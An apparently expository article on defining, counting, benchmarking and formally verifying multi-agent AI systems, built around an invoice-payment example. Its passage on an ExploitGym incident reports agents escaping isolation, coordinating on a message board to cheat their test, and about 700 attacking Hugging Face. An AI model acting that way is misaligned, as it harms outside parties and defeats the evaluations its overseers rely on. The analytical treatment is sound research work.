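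With an orchestrator and workers, the answer depends on whether the workers keep any state between tasks. A search worker that begins each task with an empty context is a function call, while one that keeps its earlier searches and can respond to "find more like the second one" passes the test. Claude Code teammates, which have their own context windows and can exchange several messages, would probably pass too. Oddly, if the developers let the orchestrator read each worker's full transcript, the workers' state is no longer private, so the system stops being multi-agent even if it takes exactly the same actions.

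Negotiating agents with different owners easily pass the test. A supplier's agent and the company's agent might haggle over a price, each with a limit that the other cannot see. Yet Goldberg's example of negotiation would also work with two copies of one agent run by one person, so the test does not depend on ownership. Ownership matters a great deal to the company, because it can inspect and restrict its own agent but must be prepared for any message from the supplier's.

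For verification, persistence matters whether or not the state is private. If the reader, checker and payer start fresh on each invoice and store nothing they can read when handling a later one, a verifier can consider one invoice at a time. If the payer keeps its context, a sentence in Monday's invoice may influence a payment on Friday, so the verifier has to consider sequences of invoices. The same is true if that sentence is in the shared store, where every role can read it, although Goldberg would then count only one agent. In a footnote on this kind of case, he says that a function with access to a writable store can imitate memory, and asks readers to treat it as a cheat.

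*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) observes that the agents in a workflow often share one base model and differ only in their prompts, tools and positions, and asks whether a single agent could act out the whole workflow in one conversation. If the invoice system were run this way, the payer's context would contain the supplier's email itself and not just the reader's message about it, so a false claim of approval would have one less step to get through.

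### Replies to the critics

Central orchestration is probably good enough for many tasks. La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that tools from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI rely on workflows or orchestrators, without special social training. But how useful a system is doesn't determine whether it counts as multi-agent. The company could be happy with an orchestrator that pays its invoices and still call the system a modular program.

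Ferrarotti and colleagues respond to the position paper by name. They treat social training as one design choice among several, and say that developers face the question of how influence spreads between agents whichever they choose. They also reject the separate argument that models trained on similar data will all behave alike, because agents with identical pre-training can produce different collective outcomes depending on how they start, which agents interact, and what each has in its context. Their point fits Goldberg's test, which also allows identical copies. It also means that a tester who has examined one instance thoroughly may still not know how ten will behave together.

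Dignum and Dignum take a more radical position, that "true agency only emerges in relation to others". They point out that any meaningful environment already contains other agents, whether human, artificial or institutional. On this view, a single agent that makes payments is already in a multi-agent setting because it deals with suppliers, staff and a bank, and the number of model calls matters little. The position is a useful corrective to tests that put one agent in an empty world, but it does not help classify software architectures, since nearly every deployed system would count as multi-agent.

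Dignum and Dignum also list what current systems lack by the standards of older research, including explicit beliefs and goals, norms, and ways of tracking whom to trust. They mark negotiation as absent too. This seems too strong unless they mean explicit mechanisms for negotiation, since Ferrarotti and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which language-model agents negotiated. Dignum and Dignum propose starting with a traditional agent and letting a language model fill in particular parts, while the agent checks that each result is as expected.

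### Comparing one agent with many

The definition also affects whether multi-agent systems appear to work better than single agents. A team usually makes more model calls than one agent, so it may score higher just because of the extra calls. A fair comparison holds some resource equal, and recent studies have chosen different resources.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and a final step joins their outputs. A centralised team has an orchestrator, a decentralised team debates until it reaches a consensus, and a hybrid team combines an orchestrator with some direct messages between workers. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks. They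 kept the tools, prompts and maximum total number of iterations the same for all arrangements.

The results depended heavily on the task. On a finance benchmark, centralised teams averaged 63 per cent and single agents 35 per cent, a relative gain of about 81 per cent. The work is easy to divide, because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. On PlanCraft, a planning benchmark based on the game Minecraft, independent teams scored 17 per cent and single agents 57 per cent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks and crafted the item. A centralised team gave the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, which added messages but no useful information. Across tasks, extra agents tended not to help once a single agent scored above about 45 per cent.

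Kim and colleagues report that teams did 0.3 per cent worse than a single agent on average. That average depends on counting independent teams, whose members never communicate, as multi-agent systems. The paper's figures for each benchmark imply that independent teams did about 12 per cent worse on average, and that the three kinds of team that communicate did nearly 4 per cent better. That gain comes entirely from the finance benchmark, and on the other five the communicating teams did about 11 per cent worse on average.

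The study has some limits. With equal iterations, the teams still needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. Two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks for each configuration, and developers have since released models stronger than all nine in the study. A formula fitted to the results correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the configurations held back to test it, but explained less than 40 per cent of the variation in scores.

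The paper reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on tokens in the logs. They need care in discussions of safety because the teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, instead gave each system the same budget of thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model spends on intermediate reasoning, not counting the prompt or the final answer. They compared a single agent with five team designs on questions that require several linked facts, using Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini models. The single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for any of the systems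 to reason usefully.

They also offer a mathematical reason. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context that a single agent sees, and M the messages that agents in a team write on the basis of C. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Put simply, a summary of a document cannot reveal more about the answer than the document does. An ideal reader would therefore never do worse with the document. Real models overlook things in long contexts, so Tran and Kiela expect that a well-designed team can sometimes win when the context is long or noisy. The argument also assumes that one agent could have had all the information. That is false for a buyer and a seller who keep their price limits from each other.

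#### How the definition can change the winner

In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) re-examined nine published studies, including both of these. He counts a system as multi-agent only if at least one model call can read the output of a separate line of calls, which makes majority voting a single-agent method. In Choi and colleagues (2025), also among the nine, a single run of the model averaged 67.0 per cent, a debate among five agents 71.5 per cent, and a majority vote over five answers 74.7 per cent. Voting scored highest, so a single-agent method won under his definition, but a multi-agent system won if five separate voters are a multi-agent system, as Kim and colleagues' treatment of independent teams suggests.

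The table applies the wording of three definitions to the same four cases.

| Case | Goldberg | Kim and colleagues | Sajjadi Mohammadabadi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over separate runs | No | Yes, if each run is an agent | No |
| Role-play pipeline, one call per role | No | Yes, if each role is an agent | No, if the calls form a single line |
| Orchestrator with parallel workers | Only if workers keep private state between calls | Yes | Yes |
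| Independently owned negotiators | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tran and Kiela's main multi-agent design is a pipeline in which a planner breaks up the question, workers take the steps in order, and an aggregator writes the answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classifies this design as one agent that thinks for longer. The teams in Tran and Kiela's study trail the single agent by an average of 0.7 percentage points if the pipeline is included, but lead by 0.2 points if it is excluded. Both differences are tiny, but someone who reports only which side was ahead would get opposite answers depending on how they classify the pipeline.

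Across the nine studies, teams beat a single run in 123 of the comparisons that also had a repeated-sampling baseline, but in 53 of those 123 they did not beat that baseline. Six of the nine studies are sceptical audits, so these counts apply to this collection and not to the whole field. They still show that gains from extra samples can easily be mistaken for gains from teamwork.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that communication adds no information about the answer when no outside tool gives feedback and the agents' separate evidence adds nothing to what they all share. It may still help a model use the information it already has. A team is more promising when its agents know different things, and he tested this case with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Each of five agents saw the same four criteria, which favoured a wrong answer, and two of six further criteria, which favoured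 the right one. Debate found the right answer 18 per cent of the time, and voting with nearly as many tokens found it 1 per cent of the time. Both did worse than guessing among the four options, which would have been right 25 per cent of the time, while a single call with all the evidence was right 92.5 per cent of the time.

The agents mostly failed to share what they knew. Every agent mentioned all of its private criteria in only 6 per cent of the problems. A stronger model might do much better, but any team with private state faces the same difficulty. If the checker in the invoice system notices an unfamiliar bank account but leaves it out of its message, the payer is no better informed than it would be without a checker.

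## How many agents are in a population of agents?

It seems natural to count three agents in the invoice system built from language models, one for each role. An engineer who looks after the servers might count one, and someone reading the month's logs might count thousands. Each answer could be correct, because each counts something different. The choice of what to count matters more as the numbers grow, since people now cite large numbers of agents as evidence of how capable or dangerous a system is. They also speak of "populations" of agents, meaning all the agents that can affect one another in a system, whoever runs them.

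### Six ways to count the invoice system

Suppose the company receives 200 invoices a day, and each role starts with an empty context for every invoice. All three roles run in one program and log in to the accounting software with the same password.

| Unit | Count | What the count helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Set of weights | 1 | Finding faults that all copies share |
| Instance | 600 a day | Tracing which contexts a false message reached |
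| Role in a prompt | 3 | Seeing how the work is divided |
| Process (a running program) | 1 | Stopping or restarting the system |
| Registered account | 1 | Blocking access |
| Owner's deployment | 1 | Deciding who is responsible |

The number of instances depends on small design choices. If the payer kept one context all day, there would be 401 instances instead of 600, even if the system made the same payments. The number of processes would rise to three if the programmers ran each role separately.

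None of these counts includes the suppliers' agents. If 40 suppliers use language-model agents to write their invoices, those agents can affect the payer through their emails, so they belong to the population, though the company may not know they exist.

### What published head counts refer to

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but many found a shared message board, and some then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

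METR counts each run with its own transcript as one agent. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them. To find those that used the main board, it searched their transcripts for the board's location followed by the two letters that agents put at the start of their messages. The search found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from an internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. The search would also have found agents that read the board without posting.

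The figure of 700 is less certain. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read about 1,300 transcripts and mark those in which the agent attacked Hugging Face or did something that clearly served the attack, such as looking online for exposed passwords. "Joined the attack" therefore covers more than breaking in. METR also warns that the AI agents it used for analysis made mistakes, and that it may not have caught them all. The two figures are easy to mix up. CBS News first says in *What is an "AI swarm"* that roughly 1,200 agents divided up the work of the hack, and later that 700 took part.

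Even a transcript doesn't always correspond to one continuous memory. METR found an agent that had lost its memory of part of its activity when its software environment reset, and later came across messages it had written but did not remember sending. A piece of work could also continue from one transcript to another. The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841 and gave its notes to a later agent with the same task and a larger budget. METR at first thought "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of a project, and only later learned that it was part of an agent's name.

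Anthropic's best-known figure is the number of agents at work at any one time, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports as about 30,000 in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the number as over 30,000 "at the company", without mentioning that it covers only one platform.

A snapshot doesn't show how many agents ran over a day or a month. In a steady system, the number running at once equals the number started per hour multiplied by the average length of a run in hours. If a run lasted an hour on average, Anthropic would have started 720,000 agents a day; if it lasted a day, 30,000. Neither report gives the length of a run, but Mint reports that a monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions that month. If all of them came from those 30,000 agents, each made a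 decision about every 80 seconds.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which describes an attempt on a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion, also gives only the number of agents running at once. That number was "on the order of 10,000" for the group that produced OpenAI's solution. Other groups worked on other versions of the problem, and OpenAI doesn't give a total. Partway through, OpenAI moved the agents to a further-trained version of the model. Someone who counts agents by weights would say that new agents replaced the old ones, while someone who counts by context might say that the same agents continued.

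The number of registered accounts can be a poor guide to the number of running agents. Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, is meant for AI agents to post on while people watch. Soon afterwards, the security company Wiz found Moltbook's database exposed and reported 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner. According to Wiz, anyone could register agents in bulk, and the site had no way to check whether an account was run by an agent or by a person with a script. The 1.5 million is therefore a count of registrations, and we cannot tell from it how many instances were active or how many of them used the same few models.

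Large simulations often have far more agents than separate answers from a language model. In *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, Chopra and colleagues (2024) used a framework called AgentTorch to simulate 8.4 million people in New York City during the COVID-19 pandemic. Calling a language model for each person at every step would have cost too much, so they grouped people into types by demographic characteristics, asked the model how each type would behave, and turned its answers into probabilities. The simulation then chose each person's behavior at random, using the probabilities for their type.

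This is a reasonable way to save money, but simulating 8.4 million people does not check the model's judgement 8.4 million times. Suppose the model implies that 60 per cent of people of a certain type would stay at home, when the true figure is 50 per cent. If the city has 100,000 people of that type, the simulated share will usually fall within 0.3 percentage points of 60, so the large number of people makes the wrong answer look precise.

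### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand opinions

Something similar happens when every agent makes its own model calls. Suppose 1,000 instances of the checker each estimate the chance that a certain invoice is fraudulent, and the company takes the average. The instances have the same weights and probably the same prompt and documents, so whatever misleads one is likely to mislead many others. The average will therefore probably retain errors that would mostly cancel out if they were independent.

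Statisticians have a standard correction for this, which they also use for surveys that interview several people from one household. The effective number of agents is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the actual number and r is the average correlation between the errors of two agents. A correlation of 0 means that one agent's error gives no linear guide to another's, and 1 means that their errors rise and fall together exactly.

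The formula comes from the variance of the agents' average error, which measures how widely that average scatters. If each agent's error has variance v, the average of n independent errors has variance v/n. If each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is the number of independent agents whose average error would have the same variance.

| Actual number | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
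|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

A thousand agents with a correlation r of 0.3 are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones. Adding more would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. Even a correlation of 0.01 limits it to 100.

The formula assumes that every agent's error has the same variance and that the average gives each agent equal weight. It measures only scatter, so it misses errors that all the agents share. If every agent overestimates the risk by the same amount, the average will too. The formula also doesn't measure how much work the agents can do, since 1,000 agents can still read 1,000 invoices.

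It doesn't measure the danger of a bad payment either. Suppose each of 1,000 payers has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the company's rule today. If their failures are independent, at least one will almost certainly break it. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the chance that any payer breaks it is only 1 per cent, but if one does, all 1,000 do. A company that could absorb a few bad payments but not a thousand might reasonably prefer independent failures.

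#### When voting makes things worse

Groups of people often do better than their members. In Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026), the philosopher Christian List describes a study of multiple-choice exams by the political scientist Nicholas Miller. A hypothetical student who always gave the class's most common answer scored much better than the real students did on average. List explains this result with Condorcet's jury theorem. In its simplest form, the theorem applies to a question with two answers and voters who err independently, each more likely to be right than wrong. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty.

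Copies of one model can break both conditions. Suppose one invoice in five is misleading, and each checker has a 60 per cent chance of misjudging a misleading invoice and a 5 per cent chance of misjudging any other. A single checker is then wrong on 16 per cent of invoices. A majority vote of 1,000 checkers is wrong on about 20 per cent, because it gets almost every misleading invoice wrong and almost every ordinary one right. The correlation between the checkers' errors is about 0.36.

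If the misleading invoices fooled each checker only 40 per cent of the time, the vote would get nearly all of them right. Voting among copies can help a lot when a typical run is right, as it did in the experiment by Choi and colleagues, but otherwise it does harm.

#### How correlated models are

Using different models should reduce the correlation, but perhaps by less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. For questions with four options, the figure would be about 33 per cent if each model chose at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and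 more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when different companies had built them.

The 60 per cent is not the r in the formula, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong, while r also depends on how often one model is wrong and the other right. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. Still, the study is good evidence that switching suppliers doesn't guarantee independence. Two copies of one model are probably more alike than two different models.

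The Hugging Face incident suggests other ways for agents to fail together. Many agents on the board believed that the test's scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had got their answers. METR understands that OpenAI had not included such a check. Agents had read the same paper about the test and were exchanging messages about it, so hundreds of agents holding this belief did not count as hundreds of independent confirmations. Then, early on July 12th, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process probably caused this. The stop had nothing to do with what the agents believed, but it would still have falsified a claim that enough of them would always be running.

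Ferrarotti and colleagues, however, argued that identical copies can act differently when their contexts differ. So r has to be measured separately for each task and arrangement. For example, r measured on exam questions may be a poor estimate of r for work on invoices.

### When the group is the agent

If many instances share notes and divide up their work, it might make sense to count the group as one agent. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher interviewed by CBS News, compares a swarm of AI agents to a bee colony and suggests that the colony may be better viewed as a single mind.

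List has a more precise account, which he helped to develop for firms and states. He told Franklin and Rachman that an agent must have a representation of its environment, have goals, and be able to interact with its environment in pursuit of them. A well-organised company can meet all three conditions, but a crowd moving through a public square does not, even if it has emergent properties such as patterns of flow that no single person intended.

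The agents on the message board were more organised than a crowd. METR describes projects involving dozens or hundreds of them. One coordinator, the agent that had inherited PHASEONE10841's notes, sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents developed conventions such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to manage shared work. One could say that the board represented their situation, that their goal was to find a general way to cheat the test, and that they could act on outside systems to pursue it.

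However, the group's goal might just be many similar goals, since each agent with an impossible task had its own reason to want a general cheat. But it is hard to explain that way why some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would get information for the others. METR also found conflict between agents, though, and cautions that its AI analysts may have made the activity look more coordinated than it was. The case for a group agent seems fairly good for the largest projects and weaker for all 1,200 agents together.

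A group can be an agent while its members are agents too, as with a firm and its employees, so the invoice system could contain three agents and also be a fourth. Counting the group as an agent changes what a promise covers. Suppose the company promises that no agent both reads outside email and moves money. This is true of each instance, because the reader has no payment tool and the payer never opens the suppliers' emails, but not of the group, which does both. A false claim in an email can still reach the payer through the reader.

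List also considers who is responsible for harm. When nobody can trace a harm to any one person, the law can sometimes hold a corporation liable as a whole and make it pay compensation. He doesn't think all of this carries over to AI, and asks what could take the place of a corporation's assets when the group consists of AI systems. In his earlier paper on group agency and artificial intelligence, List suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents or someone has arranged for liability to transfer.

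Group agency doesn't require consciousness. *AI: the swarm is here*, a post by a researcher who blogs as baronca, uses "collective cognition" for what the parts of a system can know and do together, whether or not any of them is conscious. The post leaves open when a larger population becomes a different kind of system.

### Counting computation instead

In *Position*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Meyerson and Qiu (2025) suggest a way of analysing these systems that does not depend on the number of agents. They define an agent as a self-contained program with a specific role, driven by a language model. People often choose these roles by intuition, copying human organisations, and Meyerson and Qiu think the resulting designs are far from the most efficient.

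One proposal is to treat the whole system as an algorithm in which a language model performs some of the steps. The basic unit of computation is a forward pass, which runs an input through the network once. A pass normally produces one token, so one model call may take hundreds of passes. Asymptotic analysis, a standard method in computer science, is then used to study how the total computation grows as the problem gets larger.

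For example, suppose the company wants to find duplicates among 1,000 invoices whose wording varies so much that comparing them requires a language model. Comparing every pair takes 499,500 model calls. If ordinary code first sorts the invoices by amount and the model compares only neighbours, the task takes 999 calls, though it could miss a duplicate if the supplier had changed the amount. Doubling the number of invoices roughly quadruples the calls in the first design and doubles them in the second. In either design, the number of comparisons would be the same with one agent or a hundred.

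Counting computation also avoids some of the difficulty with OpenAI's mathematics run. OpenAI says the agents used about 130 billion output tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem, a total that is the same whether or not the change of model created new agents. But a pass through a large model takes more computation than a pass through a small one, so totals from different models are hard to compare. Meyerson and Qiu list randomness, error correction and asynchronous operation as directions for further research, and real systems have to deal with all of them.

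Their unit measures cost, but a system that costs little to run can still be dangerous. For example, the payer can request a transfer of 4,000 with only one short model call.

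## How is a small software agent formally verified?

Whether the invoice system can ever pay 4,000 without approval depends on what it can do in each state. A verifier can work this out completely for the first build, which uses hand-written rules. Researchers developed the methods for doing so largely for programs that control robots, satellites and aircraft. Many of these researchers chose BDI agents, which have explicit beliefs, desires and intentions.

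### How a BDI agent chooses an action

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, whose work originally concerned how people reason about what to do (*Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, 2020). In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe beliefs as the agent's information about itself, other agents and its environment, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are the agent's long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. In their software, a goal becomes an intention when the agent has selected a plan for reaching it.

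The agent repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. Perceive: it collects new information, for example that a member of staff has pressed the approval button for invoice 17.
2. Update beliefs: it stores "invoice 17 is approved".
3. Select a plan: it looks for a plan that fits its current goals and beliefs.
4. Act: it carries out the plan's next step, such as making a transfer, and starts again.

A programmer writes the plans in advance. In Gwendolen, a programming language for agents that people intend to verify, each plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. The trigger is usually a new goal or belief, the guard lists conditions on what the agent believes, and the body lists the steps to take. A plan for paying a large invoice might look like this:

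```
+!settle(N) : { B read(N), B over(N), B approved(N), ~B paid(N) }
    <- pay(N), +paid(N);
```

Here "+!settle(N)" is a new goal to settle invoice number N. "B" means that the agent believes something, and "~B" means that it does not. Believing a fact means only that the fact is in the agent's store or follows from the store's contents by rules the programmer wrote. If the guard holds, the agent pays the invoice and records the belief that it has paid it.

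Such a program gives a verifier the states and the transition relation that model checking needs. A state consists of the agent's stored beliefs, goals and intentions. The agent's plans, together with the information that might arrive, determine the transition relation, which lists the states that can follow each state. A language-model agent has no such set of plans for a verifier to read.

Dantas and colleagues give the usual mathematical form of a model, a Kripke structure M = (S, S₀, R, L). S is a finite set of states, S₀ contains the states in which a run can start, R is the transition relation, and L lists the basic facts true in each state. M ⊨ φ means that the model M satisfies the specification φ.

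### The invoice rule in 16 states

Suppose a single BDI agent handles one invoice, and leave out the checker to keep the example small. Four yes-or-no facts describe the state: whether the agent has read the invoice, whether the amount is over 1,000, whether a person has approved it, and whether the agent has paid it. Four such facts have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. The company's rule becomes

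G((paid and over) implies approved),

where G means "always", that is, in every state of every run. The part inside the brackets is false only when the agent has paid an invoice over 1,000 that nobody has approved. Two of the 16 states fit that description, one in which the agent has read the invoice and one in which it has not.

The agent's plans are to read each new invoice, pay it if the amount is within the limit, and otherwise ask for approval and pay once it has it. Staff can approve an invoice only after the agent asks. The supplier decides the amount, so the model checker has to start from both possibilities, states 1 and 4 in the table.

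| State | Read | Over | Approved | Paid | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No | The agent reads it (state 2) |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | No | The agent pays it (state 3) |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Nothing more |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | No | The agent reads it (state 5) |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | No | No | A person approves it (state 6), or nobody does (state 5 again) |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The agent pays it (state 7) |
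| 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing more |

The checker follows every possible step until it finds no new states, and it reaches only these seven. The remaining nine, such as the state in which the agent has paid an invoice it never read, cannot occur. Neither of the two bad states is among the seven, so the rule holds in every run, however long.

#### A faulty plan

Now suppose the programmer forgets a condition in the plan for small invoices. It should apply to an invoice that the agent has read, that is not over the limit and that is still unpaid, but the programmer leaves out the part about the limit. In state 5, the agent can now pay at once. That leads to an eighth state, in which it has read and paid an invoice over 1,000 without approval. The model checker reports that the rule fails and returns a counterexample, which is a run that breaks it:

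1. An invoice over 1,000 arrives (state 4).
2. The agent reads it (state 5).
3. The agent pays it, although nobody has approved it (state 8).

A tester could easily miss this fault. Two plans apply in state 5, one for asking and one for paying. If the agent asked first in every test, and the staff answered quickly, the tester would see only approved payments. The checker tries both plans, and its counterexample shows the programmer where to look, since the fault must lie in whatever allowed the last step.

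#### Checking that invoices get paid

The company's rule never requires a payment, so someone verifying the agent would want a second specification, such as G(approved implies F paid), where F means "eventually". The correct agent satisfies this because its only way out of state 6 is to pay.

It doesn't satisfy the simpler requirement that every invoice is eventually paid. The counterexample this time is a loop in which the agent reads a large invoice, and then state 5 repeats forever because nobody approves the invoice. Dantas and colleagues describe the standard way to find such loops. The checker turns the opposite of the specification into an automaton, a simple machine that accepts exactly the runs that break the specification. It then combines this automaton with the model and searches for a cycle that both allow. If it finds none, the specification holds.

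The company could add the assumption that staff eventually approve every request. The demand would then hold, but only if staff behave that way.

#### How fast the states multiply

If the agent handles ten invoices at the same time, they have 7 to the power 10 reachable combinations of states, or about 282 million. *MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015), a paper on the model checker of that name, reports that current techniques can handle 10 to the power 25 states or more. Thirty invoices would have about that many combinations.

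Checkers handle so many states partly by storing sets of them as formulas instead of listing each one. For example, the formula "paid, over and not approved" covers both bad states. Here the verifier can more easily prove the property for a single invoice, because no invoice affects any other and the proof therefore applies to them all. That would no longer be true if the invoices shared a monthly budget.

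### Checking the program itself

The table is a description that somebody wrote, and it might not match the agent's code. AJPF, short for Agent Java PathFinder, avoids this problem by checking the program the agent will run. Rafael Bordini, Louise Dennis and others developed it from Java PathFinder, a model checker from NASA's Ames Research Center.

A Gwendolen program runs on an interpreter written in Java. AJPF runs this interpreter on a special Java virtual machine that saves its state at each choice and can return to try another. The person verifying the agent also writes a small artificial environment that sends the agent random information. AJPF follows every possible outcome of each random draw. To limit the number of branches, Dennis and colleagues let the information change only when the agent acts.

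The agent therefore receives every combination of the chosen inputs, including strange ones. In a cruise control example, Dennis and colleagues included the case in which the driver brakes and accelerates at the same time. They point out that even this case may be realistic, because a broken sensor could report it.

AJPF's specifications combine words like "always" and "eventually" with statements about an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and most recent action. For the invoice agent, one specification might be that whenever it pays an invoice it believes to be over 1,000, it believes a person has approved that invoice. This is weaker than the company's rule, which concerns whether a person actually approved the invoice.

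The method is still in use. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends a BDI agent for a robot's high-level decisions, partly because AJPF can check the agent before deployment without slowing it down in operation. The paper also suggests translating the formal properties into ordinary language so that people without mathematical training can judge whether the properties match the requirements. The translation would be useful, but it would not speed up the checking.

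#### Satellites in formation

Dennis and colleagues tried AJPF on software for small satellites that fly in formation in low Earth orbit. Conventional control software steers each satellite, while an agent makes decisions such as when to request a route or change fuel lines. Each satellite has thrusters in three directions, and each thruster has two fuel lines. If one line breaks, the agent should switch to the other and still get the satellite to its position.

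The team had not written this code with verification in mind, and had already tested it in simulation and on physical models. They had also used a "gremlin" program to insert hardware failures. Model checking still found cases that the agent did not handle. For example, it might learn of a newly broken thruster after it had abandoned the manoeuvre, or a thruster it had just repaired might break again. The team added plans for these cases. This is good evidence that model checking can find faults that careful testing misses.

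The table gives some of the results. Every property concerns what the agent believes. A state here combines a state of the program with a stage in checking the formula.

| Property | What could vary | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | No thruster failures | 33 | 10 seconds |
| It believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | Failures in all three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
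| It believes it is holding its position, after changing fuel lines if necessary | Failures in one thruster | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| The leader believes that four satellites have formed a line | Messages from the four | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| The leader believes that the four have changed from a square to a line | Messages from the four | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

These numbers are far smaller than 10^25. AJPF is slow because it runs the real program to produce each new state, and some states require a lot of logical reasoning. That is why checking 2,890 states could take less time than checking 1,381. A modern computer would be faster than the ordinary laptop the team used, but each extra input still multiplies the number of cases to check.

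The specification can also become too large. Dennis and colleagues wanted to prove that a satellite recovers from failures in any of its three thrusters, assuming that changing fuel lines works. Each thruster needed its own assumptions in the formula, and with all three the automaton was too big to build in a reasonable time, so they proved recovery for only one thruster.

#### Unmanned aircraft

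In *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues asked whether model checking could help show regulators that a pilotless aircraft makes the decisions a human pilot should. They chose three of the British Rules of the Air: an aircraft must turn right when it meets another head-on, make all turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and not taxi without permission. The two turning rules can conflict when another aircraft approaches head-on near an aerodrome.

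The researchers wrote an agent with 36 plans in the Gwendolen language and checked it with the AJPF model checker. To test whether AJPF would detect a fault, they introduced one. The agent normally avoids an approaching aircraft before it corrects its heading, but in the faulty version neither task had priority, so the agent could begin to turn right and then turn left. AJPF found the fault when they checked the agent against the head-on rule.

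They also wrote simpler versions of the aircraft for two general-purpose model checkers, SPIN and PRISM, which took milliseconds to check them, while AJPF took minutes or hours. But AJPF checked a program that could itself run, and more complicated decisions were easier to express in the BDI language. Anyone who used only the simpler versions would have to show separately that they matched the aircraft's software.

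In an extended version, the agent also considers what the other aircraft seems to intend. If the other aircraft's left wing drops, it is probably about to turn left, and a right turn by the agent would make a collision more likely. The extended agent therefore turns left, which violates the original formula for the head-on rule. The researchers replaced that formula with separate formulas for when the other aircraft intends to turn left, when it intends to turn right, and when its intention is unknown. The extended agent satisfied all of them.

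They argue that a good human pilot would do the same, and that all the Rules of the Air allow such judgement. The argument is sensible, but a regulator would have to accept their reading of the rule before the proof could count as evidence of compliance. A later paper, *Generating certification evidence for autonomous unmanned aircraft*, gives examples of 23 properties drawn from the rules and from notions of good airmanship, and combines the proofs with flight simulation.

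### What an agent knows and what it can bring about

An agent in MCMAS is more general than a BDI program. Lomuscio and colleagues describe each agent by its private local states, its possible actions, a protocol for which actions it may take in each local state, and rules for how its local state changes after all agents have acted. They describe the environment in the same way. Such an agent needs no goals or plans, so a thermostat or a communication channel can be one.

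The verifier writes this description in a special language, and MCMAS checks the description, not the agent's code. According to *Logic Column 19* (2007), the tool computes all the reachable states, then the set of states in which the specification is true, and finally checks whether the starting states are in that set. Dennis and colleagues have explored combining the approaches by using AJPF to generate a model from a program and exporting it to MCMAS or another checker.

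#### Knowledge

MCMAS can check statements about what agents know. An agent's local state is everything the agent has access to. The agent knows a fact in a given state if the fact is true in every reachable state where its local state is the same.

Suppose the reader and the payer in the invoice system are separate agents, and the payer learns about approvals only from the reader's messages. If the reader can send "approved" by mistake, the system can reach a state where the payer has that message but nobody approved the invoice. So the payer never knows that an invoice is approved, even when it is. It could still believe so in AJPF's sense, because a belief only has to be in the payer's store.

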